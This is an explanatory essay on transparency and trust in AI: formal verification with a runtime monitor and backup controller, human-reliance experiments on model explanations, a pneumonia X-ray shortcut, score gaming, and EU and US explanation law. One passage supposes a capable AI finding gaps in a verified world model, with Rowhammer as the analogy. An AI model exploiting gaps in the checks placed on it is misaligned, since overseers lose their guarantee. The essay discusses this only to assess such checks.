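The engineers add a rule that overrides the network. If an hourly water-level reading is 2.5 metres or more, the gates must open and stay open until a reading is below 2.5. Water just under 2.5 metres at one reading can rise to almost 2.7 by the next, and then to almost 2.9 while the gates open. It then falls, so it never reaches 3 metres. This proof holds for any network, so nobody has to inspect the network's weights.

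But the reservoir can still overflow if a storm raises the water by half a metre an hour or a branch jams the gates. This wouldn't make the proof invalid, because the proof covers only the world model.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and that for most of the threats that worry people about AI, nobody has a model or measurements good enough to turn a proof into a strong guarantee about the world. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, you would have to predict what it does inside a human body. Writing the specification is a similar problem, because "nobody comes to harm" is much harder to formalise than "the water stays below 3 metres".

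A capable AI system might also find the gaps in the world model. Programmers who prove that software is correct normally assume that computer memory keeps whatever they store in it. In 2014 researchers showed that on many memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells could change the data in the rows beside it. Attackers later used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take control of computers, which a proof about the software alone would not have ruled out.

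Supporters of the framework can reasonably reply that a world model doesn't have to predict exact outcomes if it can put safe limits on the possible ones, as the reservoir model does with its 0.2 metres. The guarantee can also be a probability. If the records show that faster rises happen less than once in a thousand years, the engineers can include that figure in the proof. Dalrymple's plans also include a monitor that checks whether events stay within the world model and switches to a simpler backup controller if they don't.

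Engineers have already used proofs in this way for some physical systems. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin et al., 2015) proves when advice to climb or descend would prevent a collision between aircraft, given assumptions about how the pilots respond. It also reports cases in which the real system's advice conflicted with the theorem. The proof was therefore useful even though no one can model a pilot completely.

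These replies work best for machines with a narrow job in surroundings engineers can limit. They don't help much with a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because nobody can predict what all those people might do with its answers. So they leave out many of the systems people are most worried about.

Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines. Language models have become much better at writing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, but only 27% in Lean. A year later, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*,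 OpenAI's model needed 17 hours to formalise and verify its Navier–Stokes solution, after taking 88 hours to find it.

The verifier now looks like the easiest of the three parts. World models haven't advanced as much. The physics networks tested in 2026 weren't consistently reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which are the conditions in which a reservoir floods.

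## Whether transparency gives people good grounds for trust

A proof can give people grounds for trusting a controller they don't understand. Advocates of transparency usually hope instead that people who can see how a model works will know when to rely on it.

Increasing people's trust in a model is easier than helping them calibrate it. Calibrated trust means relying on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose a doctor gets 100 yes-or-no recommendations from a model that is right 80 times. The table shows how she might respond to them at first, and two ways explanations might change her behaviour.

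| | At first | Trusts it more | Trusts it rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Right advice rejected | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 74 | 82 |

In the middle column she accepts nearly every recommendation. She gets four more cases right than before, but catches only 2 of the program's 20 mistakes instead of 10. In the last column she accepts 70 recommendations, as many as at first, but makes 82 correct decisions. This is the only column in which she does better than the program would have done alone. Measuring only how much people trust a model, or only how accurate they are, is not enough to distinguish these changes.

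### Four experiments with apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models help people in this way. Its 3,800 participants, recruited online from the American public, estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a linear model.

All participants in an experiment saw the same apartments, the same facts about them and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights (the clear model) or only its prediction (the black box). The clear two-feature model added $350,000 to its prediction for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

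In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two were odd one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, with three. A buyer would pay little for the extra bathrooms, but the model added the full $350,000 for each, so its predictions were far too high.

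People who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it, at least in Lipton's sense of being able to simulate it. But they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. This made their estimates less accurate on ordinary apartments, where participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching the model's large errors. On the three-bathroom apartment, they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who had a black box. On the two-bathroom apartment, the planned measure showed no clear difference, but a later analysis found that people who saw the weights made larger errors about the actual sale price. People with no model did best on that apartment.

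| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did people follow the clear two-feature model more closely? | Effect of seeing the weights on catching large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original design | no | harmful |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth | no | harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | people gave their own estimates before hearing about the model | no | no clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning about odd apartments | not a main question | harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

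The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway. People moved about as far whether the prediction came from the clear two-feature model, the eight-feature black box or a black box labelled "Human Expert".

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. The results of the fourth experiment fit this explanation, since a one-line warning removed the disadvantage. The results of the third also fit, since people in that experiment looked at each apartment before they saw any weights. In the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight weights had the most information and did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices.

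The participants were members of the public doing a low-stakes task with one kind of model, and a surveyor might well have noticed the third bathroom. The researchers also benefited from transparency. They could see from the weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they used this weakness to design the odd apartments, although the same weights distracted participants from noticing how odd one of them was.

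### Trust in questionnaires and trust in decisions

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation moderate in the abstract but weak in the analysis, and weak is the better description. The results varied widely between studies.

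Most of these studies measured trust with questionnaires, but people's answers are only a rough guide to what they do. In the first apartment experiment, people were slightly more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box but followed its predictions no more closely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they took its advice, so stated reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they took it. Measuring trust, however accurately, also doesn't show whether the system deserved it.

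Studies that separate right advice from wrong advice are more useful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a program that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the program's separate conclusion from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the final advice was right 75% of the time whether the two sources agreed or not. People who saw the sources agree followed the advice more, including when it was wrong, and people who saw them disagree behaved as if they hadn't noticed. Trusting sources more when they agree is usually reasonable in everyday life, but here showing the separate conclusions made the program more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot.

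Written explanations in the same experiment did improve people's decisions. They seem to have done so by getting people to follow more advice, most of which was right, as in the middle column of the doctor's table.

Explanations written by language models have had similar effects. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when given a neutral explanation, but there was no significant effect on accuracy. The effect on how often they followed predictions was small, with a partial eta squared of 0.03, meaning the type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation left after allowing for the other factors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced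 it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

The results for doctors are somewhat more encouraging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared how 76 dermatologists performed with an AI system's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their average accuracy, giving equal weight to cases with and without melanoma, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The effect was small (Cohen's d of 0.29), and while 34 of the doctors improved, 20 got worse. The overall figures also don't show whether the doctors caught more of the system's mistakes or accepted more of its correct predictions.

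*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* comes closer to measuring calibrated trust. Its participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, before and after seeing an AI prediction. Explanations seemed to increase their confidence more when the prediction was right and reduce it more when the prediction was wrong, but the results were too uncertain to establish this.

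The results may be mixed partly because explanations often repeat what people already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive writing, which is hard to do unaided, and all three types of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations hardly helped. They added little to what people had already got from the text.

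### What it means for a process to be opaque

The people in these experiments had a few minutes to judge a case, but scientists who have years to study a model can face a similar problem. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all the parts of it that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque to her if human limits prevent her from ever knowing them all.

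Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call a process opaque to a person when she doesn't know the steps that justify its result. She may have no access to those steps, or she may be unable to check them all. A simulation with a billion steps would be opaque to her in this sense even if she had written every line of the code.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) divides transparency into three kinds and argues that people can have any one without the others. Her examples come from science.

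| Kind of transparency | What a person knows | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | which algorithm the program carries out | Climate modellers add patches that make a program work but have no basis in theory, so its real algorithm is no longer the tidy one they describe |
| Structural | how the code carries out the algorithm | Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software only when they compared the results of two packages |
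| Run | what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | Cosmic rays change stored data in telescopes carried by balloons |

Creel says that a large neural network lacks functional transparency, because even an engineer who can trace every multiplication may not know what rule it has learned. Explaining why a language model wrote 80 different biographies of Richard Feynman also required run transparency, which is knowledge of how a program ran on a particular occasion, because the differences depended on how many other requests the server was handling.

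Creel thinks scientists are right to want to see inside their programs, partly because they often have no other way to check a result. If nobody can measure what a simulation predicts, examining how the program produced the prediction may be the only way to find an error.

### The case for trusting what works

Durán and Formanek accept that most large simulations are essentially opaque, but they think scientists can still have grounds for believing the results. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If the machine reliably makes good coffee, its owner can expect the next cup to be good.

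Goldman's view doesn't require the owner to know that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that scientists must be able to give reasons for thinking it is, and they call this view computational reliabilism. The best reasons come from verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that its answers match the world. For the logistic model with room for 300 plants, someone could verify the program by checking that it gives 99.5 plants at time 10, then validate it by counting the plants in a field.

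Another reason for trust is robustness, which means that quite different models agree. Durán and Formanek give the example of two epidemic simulations, one that represented each person in Italy and one that worked with whole populations. Scientists can also point to a program's record of successes and failures or to expert judgment, though Durán and Formanek consider the latter weak by itself. They admit that each of these sources has to be reliable too, and that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends.

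Their account is about simulations, which usually start from a theory. A neural network's answers can't be verified against a theory's equations, so trust in them depends more on validation and on the track record.

Medicine provides familiar examples of relying on something without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, thinking this would stop the cancer from coming back, until trials showed that smaller operations worked just as well. Researchers also had reasons to expect that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would prevent lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because people taking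 them got the disease more often than those who weren't.

If patients are better off with a treatment that has passed a trial than with one that merely makes sense, the same should be true of diagnostic programs. A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate black box will miss some illnesses it could have caught. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, report that some authors think this preference may be a "lethal prejudice".

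One argument for interpretable systems is that doctors may prefer them, and a more accurate system does no good if doctors won't use it. Suppose that doctors working alone find 75 of every 100 tumours, doctors using an interpretable system find 85, and doctors using a black box find 90. If they use the interpretable system for 90% of patients but the black box for only 40%, they will find 84 tumours with the first and 81 with the second. This is a good reason to find out which systems doctors will use, but it doesn't show that they are right to avoid the black box. The interpretable system's advantage would disappear if doctors became willing to use the black box as often.

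The comparison with medicines has a more basic weakness. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, and although patients differ, their bodies work in much the same way. A diagnostic program also depends on the scanners, how staff record information and which patients they choose to test, all of which can differ between hospitals.

### An X-ray model in a new hospital

The neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in chest X-rays was trained to detect pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues describe training it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, where about 1% did. They then tested it on new X-rays from both places and on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals.

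| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network, on new X-rays from New York and Maryland | 0.931 |
| Ranking the same X-rays only by which hospital they came from | 0.861 |
| Network, on X-rays from Indiana | 0.815 |

The middle row shows how well a program could do in the first test without using any information about the lungs, just by rating every X-ray from New York as riskier than every X-ray from Maryland. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart almost perfectly. That ability didn't help in Indiana, where all the X-rays came from one hospital system.

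A doctor in Indiana who trusted the network because of its score of 0.931 would have been relying on past cases that weren't like her own. Durán and Formanek never recommended this. They argue that a reliable process is likely to stay reliable only in a similar situation, and that scientists have to validate a model for its intended use. The test in Indiana did that, and it revealed the drop in performance without anyone having to interpret the network's weights.

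But it is hard to know in advance which situations are similar. Patients' lungs in Indiana look like those in New York. The differences that mattered were in the scanners, the markings on the pictures and the share of patients who were ill. A doctor would only think to check these if she suspected the network was using them.

Local testing can also be slow. If 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, a hospital that tests the network on 1,000 of them will have only about ten cases. If the network finds eight, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever it bought a new scanner.

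Insight is more useful for repairing the network. The drop in AUC shows that something is wrong but not what to change. Once engineers know about the markings, they can crop them out of the pictures, retrain the network on a better mix of patients and test it again. Rudin's case for readable models depends partly on errors like this, which people may not find until they know what a model uses.

Run transparency would have helped most here. Someone who compared the share of pneumonia cases at the two training hospitals would have had good reason to suspect a shortcut before anyone used the network elsewhere. Publishing the algorithm or the weights would not have revealed this as easily. A readable model can also fail in a new hospital. The pneumonia model would fail if the hospital treated asthmatics differently, but a doctor who read its asthma term could see the problem before any patient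 was harmed.

The patient, by contrast, needs a way to question her own result. Suppose the network classifies her lungs as clear, and the hospital sends her home. She can't tell from a good average record whether the network was right about her, and the record gives her nothing to dispute. If she learns that the result depended on a marking at the edge of the picture, she or her doctor can object. The shop worker in the Robodebt example needed the same kind of information.

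*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI. Such explanations may be enough for doctors discussing an X-ray they can check for themselves. For a patient who wants to contest a decision, an inaccurate explanation could be worse than none, because she might spend her effort disputing a reason the model never used.

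A hospital can have good grounds for using a network it doesn't understand, as long as it has tested the network on enough of its own patients and keeps testing it. Without these tests, even someone who understands the network in detail can't tell how often it will be wrong. Understanding matters more for deciding what to test, fixing the problems that tests reveal, and answering a patient who thinks a result is mistaken.

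### When people know the rule

Openness can also make a model less reliable, because people who know a rule can game it by changing the feature it measures without changing what it is supposed to detect.

Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found evidence that a transparent score can be manipulated in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011). The Colombian government used a household survey to give families a poverty score from 0 to 100, and several welfare programmes accepted only families below a cut-off of 47. After local officials learned how the score was calculated, a suspiciously large number of families began to score just under the cut-off. The pattern was stronger in places with close mayoral elections, which suggests that politicians were helping families to qualify. Some of those families may well have been poor, but the score had become a less reliable measure of poverty.

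Designers can account for some gaming when they build a model. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight describe a field experiment in Kenya in which they used rules to assess people by their phone use and paid them according to the result. The researchers estimated how hard each kind of behaviour was to change and gave less weight to the kinds that were easy to fake. When people knew the rules, those designed this way performed better than ordinary learned rules.

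Keeping the model secret doesn't completely solve the problem, because people can often learn what a black box rewards by trying different inputs. People can also game tests, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a system's good record without understanding how it works. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. American regulators said in 2015 that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The cars had excellent laboratory results, and it took road tests, followed by questions about the software, to find out why.

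How easily people can game a published rule therefore depends on what it measures. A court can safely publish how many points a defendant gets for being under 25, since nobody can change their date of birth. But if a welfare office publishes how many points a family loses for owning a television, some families will soon sell or hide theirs. The office could keep those points secret and still show each family the answers it has on file. Families could then correct mistakes in their records, but they still couldn't argue that owning a television is a poor measure of wealth.

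## How the law treats opaque models and written rules

A welfare office or a lender that keeps its scoring rules secret may still have to explain its decisions. In the European Union, part of what it has to disclose depends on whether its program counts as artificial intelligence.

### What counts as an AI system in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems. Article 3 defines one as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Most software easily meets the first two conditions, because a program has enough autonomy if it produces a result that nobody specified by hand, and it doesn't have to keep learning once it is in use. The requirement that the system "infers" is harder to apply.

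Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it also recognises that a system can be built to infer either by learning from data or by reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded. That knowledge often consists of rules that people wrote, so the recital seems to both exclude and include some systems.

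The Commission tried to clear this up with draft guidelines in February 2025, and formally adopted them in July as the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission excludes:

- basic data processing, such as a database search or an ordinary spreadsheet
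- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a formula, without learning from data
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's
- systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, where it gives linear and logistic regression as examples.

The Commission's document counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI systems, so MYCIN would be one, although people wrote all its rules. Later, however, the Commission refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

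The farmer's five-rule program could count as either an expert system or basic data processing, even though the farmer gets the same advice either way. It looks like an expert system if a programmer gives the rules to an inference engine that chains them together, and like basic data processing if she writes them as a fixed sequence of instructions.

Lawyers noticed these problems as soon as the draft came out. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic behind the examples and says the Commission magnified the contradictions in the recital. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, also complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the definition unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital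 Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### Three programs under the definition

| Program | Reasons to call it AI | Reasons not to |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written benefits calculator | It produces an amount that nobody enters by hand | People wrote every rule, and it learns nothing |
| Credit scorecard fitted to past loans | A program learned the points from records of who repaid | The Commission mentions logistic regression among its exclusions, and lenders have used it for decades |
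| Neural network that scores loan applicants | It learned its weights from data | None in the guidelines |

The calculator is almost certainly outside the Act, unless its developers built it around an inference engine.

Scorecards are the hardest case. Lenders often fit them with logistic regression, and *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on that method. But the exclusion comes under a heading about improving mathematical optimisation, so a narrower reading is that it covers only programs that speed up or approximate such calculations. A scorecard does neither, and it learns from labelled examples, which is how the Commission describes supervised learning, one of the techniques it includes in the definition.

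The narrower reading seems better, because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and it would be strange to then exclude a method that so many lenders rely on. Still, the Commission says that long-established use can be a sign of basic data processing, and a lender could use this to argue that its method is excluded.

The Act covers the neural network if it judges loan applicants, but may not cover some other networks. The Commission excludes machine learning that estimates parameters for an established physics model or approximates part of a weather simulation. The yeast model, in which a network supplies one rate to two equations, might be excluded for the same reason.

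### Who has to explain what to whom

The Commission says that the Act won't impose any requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used to assess creditworthiness or decide who is entitled to public benefits.

If a software company sells a bank a neural network for deciding on loans, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 13 gives no rights to the bank's customers.

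Article 86, which Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance* reproduces, gives customers a right to an explanation. If the system's output leads to a decision that significantly affects a customer, and she thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires anyone to publish the network's weights.

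Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before then, the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the December 2027 date.

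Article 13 is one of the postponed rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter and, according to the text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. If a bank refuses a customer a loan in October 2026 and she relies on Article 86, the bank will probably answer that its system isn't legally high-risk yet. The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on whether that answer is good enough.

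She may not be entitled to an explanation later either. If a private company's high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers the company only if it significantly changes the system's design afterwards. A bank that starts using its network in early 2027 and never significantly changes the design might never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

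### The ten-euro phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives customers another right to an explanation when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is based solely on automated processing of their personal data. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". They can usually also give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. These rights apply whether or not the program counts as AI.

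In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make a contract.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a person has a right to know about an automated assessment of them. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

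CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency objected, citing trade secrecy. It had sent her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. In 2019 an Austrian court found this inadequate. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

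CK went back to court, where the judge found signs that the agency's information was false. The agency had sent her a score that suggested very good credit, but the phone company had refused her because of the assessment it received. A court-appointed expert thought CK needed to see her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

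The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The agency also had to explain any difference between the assessment it sent her and the one behind the refusal. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse its owner from explaining it. But the agency couldn't meet its duty just by giving CK a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough.

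This standard differs from most of the transparency scales. Open weights give a person white-box access, but by this reasoning they wouldn't count as an explanation. A complete trace of the calculation could also fail it, even though the trace would be perfectly faithful.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. Suppose a company accepts applicants who score at least 60 points on this invented scorecard:

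| Fact about the applicant | Points available | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments in two years | 30 | 30 |
| At least three years at the same address | 20 | 0 |
| Fewer than three recent credit applications | 15 | 15 |
| Applied during the day | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 45 |

The company could tell her that it would have accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years, which would have brought her to 65 points, or if she had applied during the day, which would have brought her to 60. An auditor could check both statements by changing the input and running the program again. An auditor could check a neural network the same way, without reading its weights.

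An explanation like this can be true and still leave out what matters most. If the company mentioned only her address, she wouldn't learn that it had marked her down for applying at night, which she would have more reason to dispute. Leaving out the time of day would probably break the Court's rule that an explanation must show people which of their data the company used. But the Court didn't require the company to show that it is fair to count applying at night, so she would have to raise that herself when she contested the decision.

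The words "actually applied" could cause trouble for companies that explain their networks with methods like LIME, whose coefficients don't describe the procedure the network followed. The judgment doesn't settle whether such explanations meet the Court's standard. A customer could argue that they don't, because they leave out the actual procedure. The company could reply that the Court asked for something short and intelligible, which has to be a simplification.

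### When the formula is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if giving it would reveal a business secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

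A judge may therefore see a formula that the applicant never sees. For the scorecard above, the judge could compare the formula with the explanation in a few minutes. For a network with millions of weights, the judge would need an expert, who would mostly have to test the network from outside. The judgment doesn't set how much a secret should count, so national courts will have to decide that case by case.

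The GDPR may also change. The EU is still negotiating a separate package on data and cybersecurity, and the law firm Freshfields reports that an agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

### Does leaving out written rules protect people?

There are good reasons to exclude written rules from most of the AI Act. Many of its high-risk duties address problems of learned systems, such as unrepresentative training data, and imposing them on every office that uses a spreadsheet would be wasteful. The people who write a rule can also explain its purpose, and a court can compare the rule with the statute it is meant to carry out.

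But a court can only do that once somebody has seen the rule and challenged it. The Robodebt formula was unlawful, and although it was short and readable, many of the people it affected didn't know how it worked. A similar scheme in Europe would probably count as basic data processing, so the people affected wouldn't have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

The GDPR would help some people affected by a hand-written formula, because applying one is automated processing too. But it may not cover cases where an official makes the final decision. If the official just approves whatever figure the calculator produces, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case might still bring the decision under the GDPR. If the official reconsiders each case, it probably wouldn't, and the person would have to rely on national administrative law, which often requires authorities to give reasons but varies from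 country to country.

The exclusion makes sense for testing and documentation but is hard to justify for explanations. An office can easily explain a rule it wrote itself, and someone who loses a benefit needs to know why, whether the program learned the rule or a civil servant wrote it.

The exclusion could also affect which models lenders choose. If the Act doesn't cover regression scorecards, a lender can avoid the Act's duties by replacing a neural network with a scorecard. Rudin would presumably welcome the simpler model, but the Act wouldn't require the lender to let customers read the scorecard.

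### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses someone credit must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The duty is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so it doesn't depend on a definition of AI.

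The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of picking the reasons from a scorecard. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 13 points for time at their address and 9 for the hour they applied. The applicant in the example got nothing for either and was above average on everything else, so the main reasons are her short time at her address and the hour she applied.

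The second reason would probably surprise her, but the lender must still give it. The credit-reporting trade association CDIA quotes the commentary as requiring the "actual reasons for denial" even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of these rules, applied them to complex models in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it advised that the duty covers all credit decisions, including those based on "black-box" models that the lender doesn't understand well enough to explain. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned lenders that ticking a reason on its sample forms is enough only if that reason is specific and is one of the main reasons for the decision. The lender in the example therefore couldn't tick "length of residence" and leave out the time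 of day.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the agency reasoned that guidance that went beyond the law shouldn't stand, and that lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. This is a general policy, not a finding that these two circulars misread the law.

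Lenders still have to give specific reasons, because the withdrawal didn't repeal the statute or Regulation B. But borrowers have lost the clearest official statement that using a complicated model doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. They can still make that argument in court, though a judge has less reason to defer to a withdrawn circular.

It is also unclear how accurate the reasons have to be. A lender using a scorecard can read the reasons from the points, but one using a neural network has to estimate how much each fact contributed, perhaps with SHAP. Two respectable methods can give different answers about which facts mattered most, and the courts don't seem to have decided which answer would be the "actual" reason.

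### What bank supervisors ask for

An applicant sees only the reasons for her own refusal, but bank supervisors can look at the whole model. From 2011, supervisors had detailed guidance on how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Supervisors expected banks to check that a model was conceptually sound, compare its predictions with outcomes, and have people who hadn't built it challenge it.

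The three federal banking agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. They also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation and monitoring, but one of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

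The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rules that have no such theory behind them. A bank's rule to hold every payment above $10,000 for inspection would normally be outside the guidance. A credit scorecard is covered because its points were produced with statistics, even though it is just as deterministic in use. This test is better than checking whether a program follows fixed rules, because it depends on where the numbers came from. But it wouldn't have covered an averaging formula like Robodebt's, which is simple arithmetic.

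The agencies also exclude generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they consider both new and changing quickly. Other neural networks remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance therefore applies when a bank validates a scorecard that its staff can read in a minute, but it does not cover a language model that summarises loan applications for the person who decides them. If that person refuses a loan, the bank must still give the applicant the specific reasons. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.
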